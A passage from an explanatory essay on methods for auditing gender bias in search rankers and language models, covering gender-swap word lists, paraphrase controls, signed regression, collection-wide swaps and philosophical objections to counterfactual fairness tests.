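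The choice of word list can change the result even when the words are plainly gendered. Orgad and Belinkov cite work by Antoniak and Mimno in which different word lists led to different conclusions about bias. Researchers can repeat the swap with several lists and report the range of results, which requires one more run per list.

A longer list of swapped words would still be binary. "Non-binary" has no opposite, so the swap can leave a passage about a non-binary person unchanged, and the test then doesn't measure how the ranker treats it. Researchers could add a version with singular "they", but that is a larger edit than replacing "he" with "she", because the verb often changes too ("she has" becomes "they have") and readers may take "they" as plural. Orgad and Belinkov expect research on non-binary genders to require new methods.

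### Swapped text that is false or odd

For the query "who discovered radium", a passage might begin "Marie Curie discovered radium with her husband". If "Marie" is on the list, the swap might produce "Mark Curie discovered radium with his wife". The passage no longer answers the question correctly, so a lower score may be justified. A swap can also turn "she was 30 weeks pregnant when she flew home" into "he was 30 weeks pregnant when he flew home". The advice about flying is the same, but the sentence is unlike most of the model's training data, and its score may fall for that reason alone.

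One solution is to leave such cases out. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that assess emergency patients, made no swapped versions of 22 cases that involved pregnancy or conditions such as ovarian and prostate complaints. This is easy with medical records, which state the complaint, but harder with 8.8 million web passages. Discarding every such text also excludes pregnant transgender men from the test.

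Human checks catch more errors. In *Counter-GAP*, Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can work out whom a pronoun refers to when the genders in a passage change. They took most of their passages from novels, where a swap is less likely to contradict history, and asked annotators to flag versions that contradicted common sense. They kept a passage only if the annotators' majority answer was the name in the same position in every version.

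The project started with 2,585 passages, each in four versions judged by three annotators, so it needed about 31,000 judgements. It ended with 1,002 passages, though part of the reduction came from balancing the genders. The models' accuracy on swapped text was within 0.6 percentage points of their accuracy on the originals, which showed that the surviving swaps were not unusually difficult. Similar checks would be feasible in a ranking study that covered only the leading candidates for each query. The top 20 passages for the 215 sensitive queries come to at most 4,300.

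A language model can also rewrite the whole passage, changing details that a word list would miss. Researchers have tried machine-written gender counterfactuals on biographies, though not to test rankers. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) presents a way to change gender in a model's internal vector for a text and convert the result back into words. With one version of the method, human annotators labelled 82% of the originally female biographies as male after the change, and 86% of the male ones as female. The rest had not clearly changed gender, so without the human check a researcher would have included many failed swaps. The annotators' answers also suggested that changing female biographies to male ones made them less readable.

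Ready-made gender-swapped texts also need checking. *Bias in Bios*, a widely used set of biographies, comes with gender-swapped versions, but according to *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023), these appear to come from simple word replacement that ignores parts of speech and names.

### Control edits

A rewrite that changes more words is also more likely to change the score for reasons unrelated to gender. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show this in *Compared to What?*, which tests language models on medical questions. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 cases, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%. The first figure alone would look like strong evidence of gender bias.

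The model's answer also depends on how many words change. In a second experiment, Llama-3.1-8B judged whether patients could manage their condition at home. Its answer changed in 6% of cases when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text, and in 14% when a paraphrase altered 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore match the control edit to the gender edit in length. With this control, neither swapping nor removing gender had a significant effect on the triage decisions of two Llama models. The experiment used only 100 cases, so it could have missed small effects.

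They also checked that the method can detect a real effect. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed the answer in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far more than paraphrasing did.

Xie and colleagues used a different control. In passages that each mention two men and two women, they first swapped the men's names with each other and the women's names with each other, which left the genders unchanged. They then swapped the genders. Across four models, changing names within a gender made 6.0% to 16.0% of predictions inconsistent, and changing gender made 7.5% to 20.8% inconsistent. The difference was significant for every model, so gender had an effect, but the name changes alone account for about four fifths of the inconsistency. Kong's estimate for name changes in retrieval was similar.

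Seshadri et al. and Kong have used name controls for ranking résumés and professional profiles, but the CRBO experiment had no comparable control. Its BM25 result roughly indicates the flaws in the procedure, but BM25 ignores most edits, so it can't show how strongly a neural ranker responds to edits in general. To measure that, researchers would need to run the same neural ranker on a collection with a control edit and compare the overlap with the one from the gender swap. If the gender swap gave a CRBO of 0.950 and the control edit gave 0.955, little of the change would be due to gender.

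The ideal control would replace each gendered word with an equally common word that has no gender. This is easy for names, since "John" can become "James", but few words are as common as "he" and can replace it without changing the meaning. A paraphrase of matched length is more practical. Yang and colleagues let a language model try each paraphrase up to 50 times to match the share of changed text to within half a percentage point. For search, researchers could paraphrase only a fixed set of candidates instead of the whole collection.

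Paraphrases are imperfect controls because they can change the meaning slightly. When they do, the control edit has a larger effect than it should, and a real gender effect may not exceed it. A null result then shows only that the gender edit had no larger effect than the paraphrase.

### Signed differences

Comparing only the amount of change can also miss a consistent direction. If paraphrases raise and lower scores at random while gender swaps always shift them towards men, both could change 14% of answers. CRBO has the same limitation because it has no sign.

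Yang and colleagues handle this with a regression on signed changes. Adapted to ranking, and with a constant c that their equation does not have, it is

$$\Delta_i = c+\beta\,d_i+\varepsilon_i$$

Here Δ is the change in a passage's score after the swap, and d is 1 if the wording changed from male to female and −1 if it changed from female to male. The coefficient β measures the ranker's preference for female wording. The constant c is any effect of the edit that is the same in both directions, such as a penalty for odd text. Suppose male passages lose 0.06 on average when their wording becomes female, and female passages lose 0.02 when theirs becomes male. Then c is −0.04 and β is −0.02. The ranker favours male wording, but 0.04 of the 0.06 drop in the first group comes from the edit itself.

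This works only if the edit damages the text equally in both directions. If changing female text to male made it less readable, as may have happened with the biographies, the extra damage would look like a preference for female wording.

Yang and colleagues tried their version on biographies of professors and nurses, asking the language model Qwen3-32B for each person's profession. The gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but changing the wording to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. A shift of that size would reduce a probability of 50% to 38%. It rarely changed an answer because the model's probabilities were nearly always much further from 50%. A consistent shift like this could matter more in a ranked list, where neighbouring passages can have almost equal scores.

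Preferences that point in opposite directions can cancel out in a signed average. Xie and colleagues found that BERT-large was almost equally accurate on male and female text (a difference of 0.5 percentage points, not significant), but swapping gender made its predictions significantly more inconsistent than changing names did. Researchers therefore need both a signed average and a measure of inconsistency, or signed results for each query.

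### How much of the collection to swap

Swapping one passage shows how it would rank if only its own gender changed. Swapping the whole collection shows how the passages would rank if everyone's gender changed. The results can differ even for a simple ranker. Suppose a female passage has a relevance of 0.80, a male one has 0.78, and the ranker adds 0.03 for female wording:

| Change | Originally female passage | Originally male passage | First |
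|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.78 | Originally female |
| Only the female passage becomes male | 0.80 | 0.78 | Originally female |
| Only the male passage becomes female | 0.83 | 0.81 | Originally female |
| Both change | 0.80 | 0.81 | Originally male |

Swapping either passage alone doesn't change the order, but swapping both does. With other scores, swapping both may not show a preference that single swaps do show. Comparing scores instead of order avoids this discrepancy, because the scores of a passage's two versions always differ by 0.03.

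A full swap also provides only one estimate. Researchers could instead swap each passage with probability one half, as Hall Maudslay and colleagues did with training text, and repeat this many times. The spread of the results would show how much the estimate depends on which passages were swapped. Comparing each passage's average rank with female wording to its average rank with male wording would also show which gender the ranker favours.

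This needs less computation than it seems to, because a cross-encoder scores each passage separately. A researcher can fetch BM25's top 1,000 passages for each query once, score the original and swapped version of each passage, and store the results. For 215 queries that takes at most 430,000 scores, and every further mix of original and swapped passages requires only sorting the stored scores. Reusing the same passages also removes the changes that re-rankers inherit from the first stage. For a dense retriever, the researcher would have to encode up to 17.6 million versions of MS MARCO's passages, but again only once.

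Adding a neutral version of each candidate would raise the cross-encoder's total to 645,000 and reveal any penalty the model applies equally to all gendered text. Writing the neutral versions is the harder part, because a replacement such as "partner" can also match a word in the query, as Chen and colleagues found. Choosing replacements that do not appear in the query would avoid this.

Researchers can also change only some of the gendered words in a text. The *EQUITRIAGE* audit includes versions that change the stated gender and pronouns but keep the name, so "Keisha, 59-year-old female" becomes "Keisha, 59-year-old male". Other versions replace "Keisha" with another Black woman's name. This separates the effect of a name from that of the pronouns, but changing the gender while keeping the name can produce an unusual combination, such as a man named Keisha.

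### Order and randomness in language-model rankers

Stored scores don't help with listwise language models, which read all the candidates together. Vohra and Ravikiran's results suggest that for these models, a passage's position in the prompt can matter at least as much as its gender.

Testing each passage in every position removes the influence of position but takes many prompts. With 20 candidates, each passage would need 20 prompts for its male version and 20 for its female version, which makes 800 prompts per query and 172,000 for the 215 sensitive queries. Drawing a few random orders and using the same ones for both versions takes fewer prompts, and the effect of position still largely cancels in the comparison.

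Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt. Yang and colleagues measured this by drawing ten answers to each medical question. They examined 24 combinations of question, model and edit, including edits to style as well as gender. In 14 of them, the edit changed the output more than repeated sampling did, but in 12 of those 14 the change was no longer significant when compared with a paraphrase. Repeating the same prompt therefore does not adequately control for a model's sensitivity to wording.

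### Whether gender can change while everything else stays fixed

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that gender is not something that can change in isolation, a deeper objection that would remain even with perfect controls.

They criticize using causal models to define discrimination. These models assume modularity, meaning that one cause-and-effect link can change while the others stay the same. In the Berkeley admissions case, a modular model has one arrow from sex to department choice and another from sex to admission. An analyst can then estimate the direct effect of sex by holding the department fixed.

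Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex means as a social category. They compare sex to Catholicism. An individual Catholic may reject papal infallibility, but the doctrine helps make Catholicism the religion it is, so it would be a mistake to subtract the influence of such beliefs and call the remainder the effect of being Catholic. Similarly, they argue, the association between mathematics and men is part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman, so an analyst who holds the department fixed removes part of the category under study.

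Tests that change a name or a pronoun face the same difficulty. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) contrasts Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument with the premise of audit studies, that if two candidates differ only in gender, only gender can explain a difference in treatment. In a search system, replacing "her" with "his" in a passage about a nurse makes the nurse male. Readers may find a male nurse less typical, so the word "nurse" does not have quite the same social meaning in both versions. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that counterfactual tests of fairness might require an incoherent theory of what some social categories are.

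The simplest reply is to limit the claim to wording. As the 2025 study of factorial designs points out, researchers in an audit change a signal of an applicant's race or gender, such as the name on a résumé, rather than the race or gender itself. A gender swap likewise changes specific words, which anyone can list. If the scores differ, the ranker is sensitive to those words, however gender is defined.

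This reply keeps the measurement valid but limits what researchers can conclude from it. A gap between "his" and "her" does not show how a ranker treats text about women in general, because such text also differs in topics and descriptions. Calling the gap unfair requires a separate argument that the wording should not matter for the query. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* that replacing race with signals or perceptions of race does not adequately solve the problem for theories of discrimination. Researchers can test wording without solving that problem, provided they do not present the result as the full effect of gender.

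In a footnote, Silva rejects a stronger version of the objection. Race has many components, and no single intervention obviously controls them all, but this does not imply that no aspect of race can be a cause. Silva's argument supports testing one aspect of gender, such as pronouns, but it does not address Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's claim that the meaning of each aspect depends on the others.

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, questions an assumption that both sides share, that a causal effect must hold everything else equal. Leavitt defines a family of effects that differ in what stays fixed. Applied to a ranker, each member of the family is an average of differences of the form

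$$s(q,\text{female},v)-s(q,\text{male},v')$$

where v and v′ stand for the rest of the text. A gender swap sets v equal to v′. At the other extreme, v comes from typical text about women and v′ from typical text about men.

Whether other traits are held equal or allowed to vary can change the finding. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment in which voters judged candidates in a Spanish-language campaign. Hispanic voters showed no detectable preference for Hispanic candidates when the other traits were held equal, but they did when those traits varied as they do between the groups. In search, letting the traits vary would include the stereotyped words that a swap misses. It would also include differences in how well the passages answer the query, so a gap would not necessarily be a fault.

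Mossé and colleagues propose making the choice explicit. They treat race as a summary of more detailed features, as "red" summarises crimson and scarlet, and ask researchers to state which features it includes. They say the same approach works for gender. One researcher might include only names and pronouns, and another might add descriptions such as "supportive", so their tests would differ. The summary is most useful when different ways of making the same change have nearly the same effect. A researcher could check this for a ranker by changing the pronouns, the names and the whole passage in separate tests. If the scores changed by different amounts, reporting three effects of wording would be more accurate than reporting one effect of gender.
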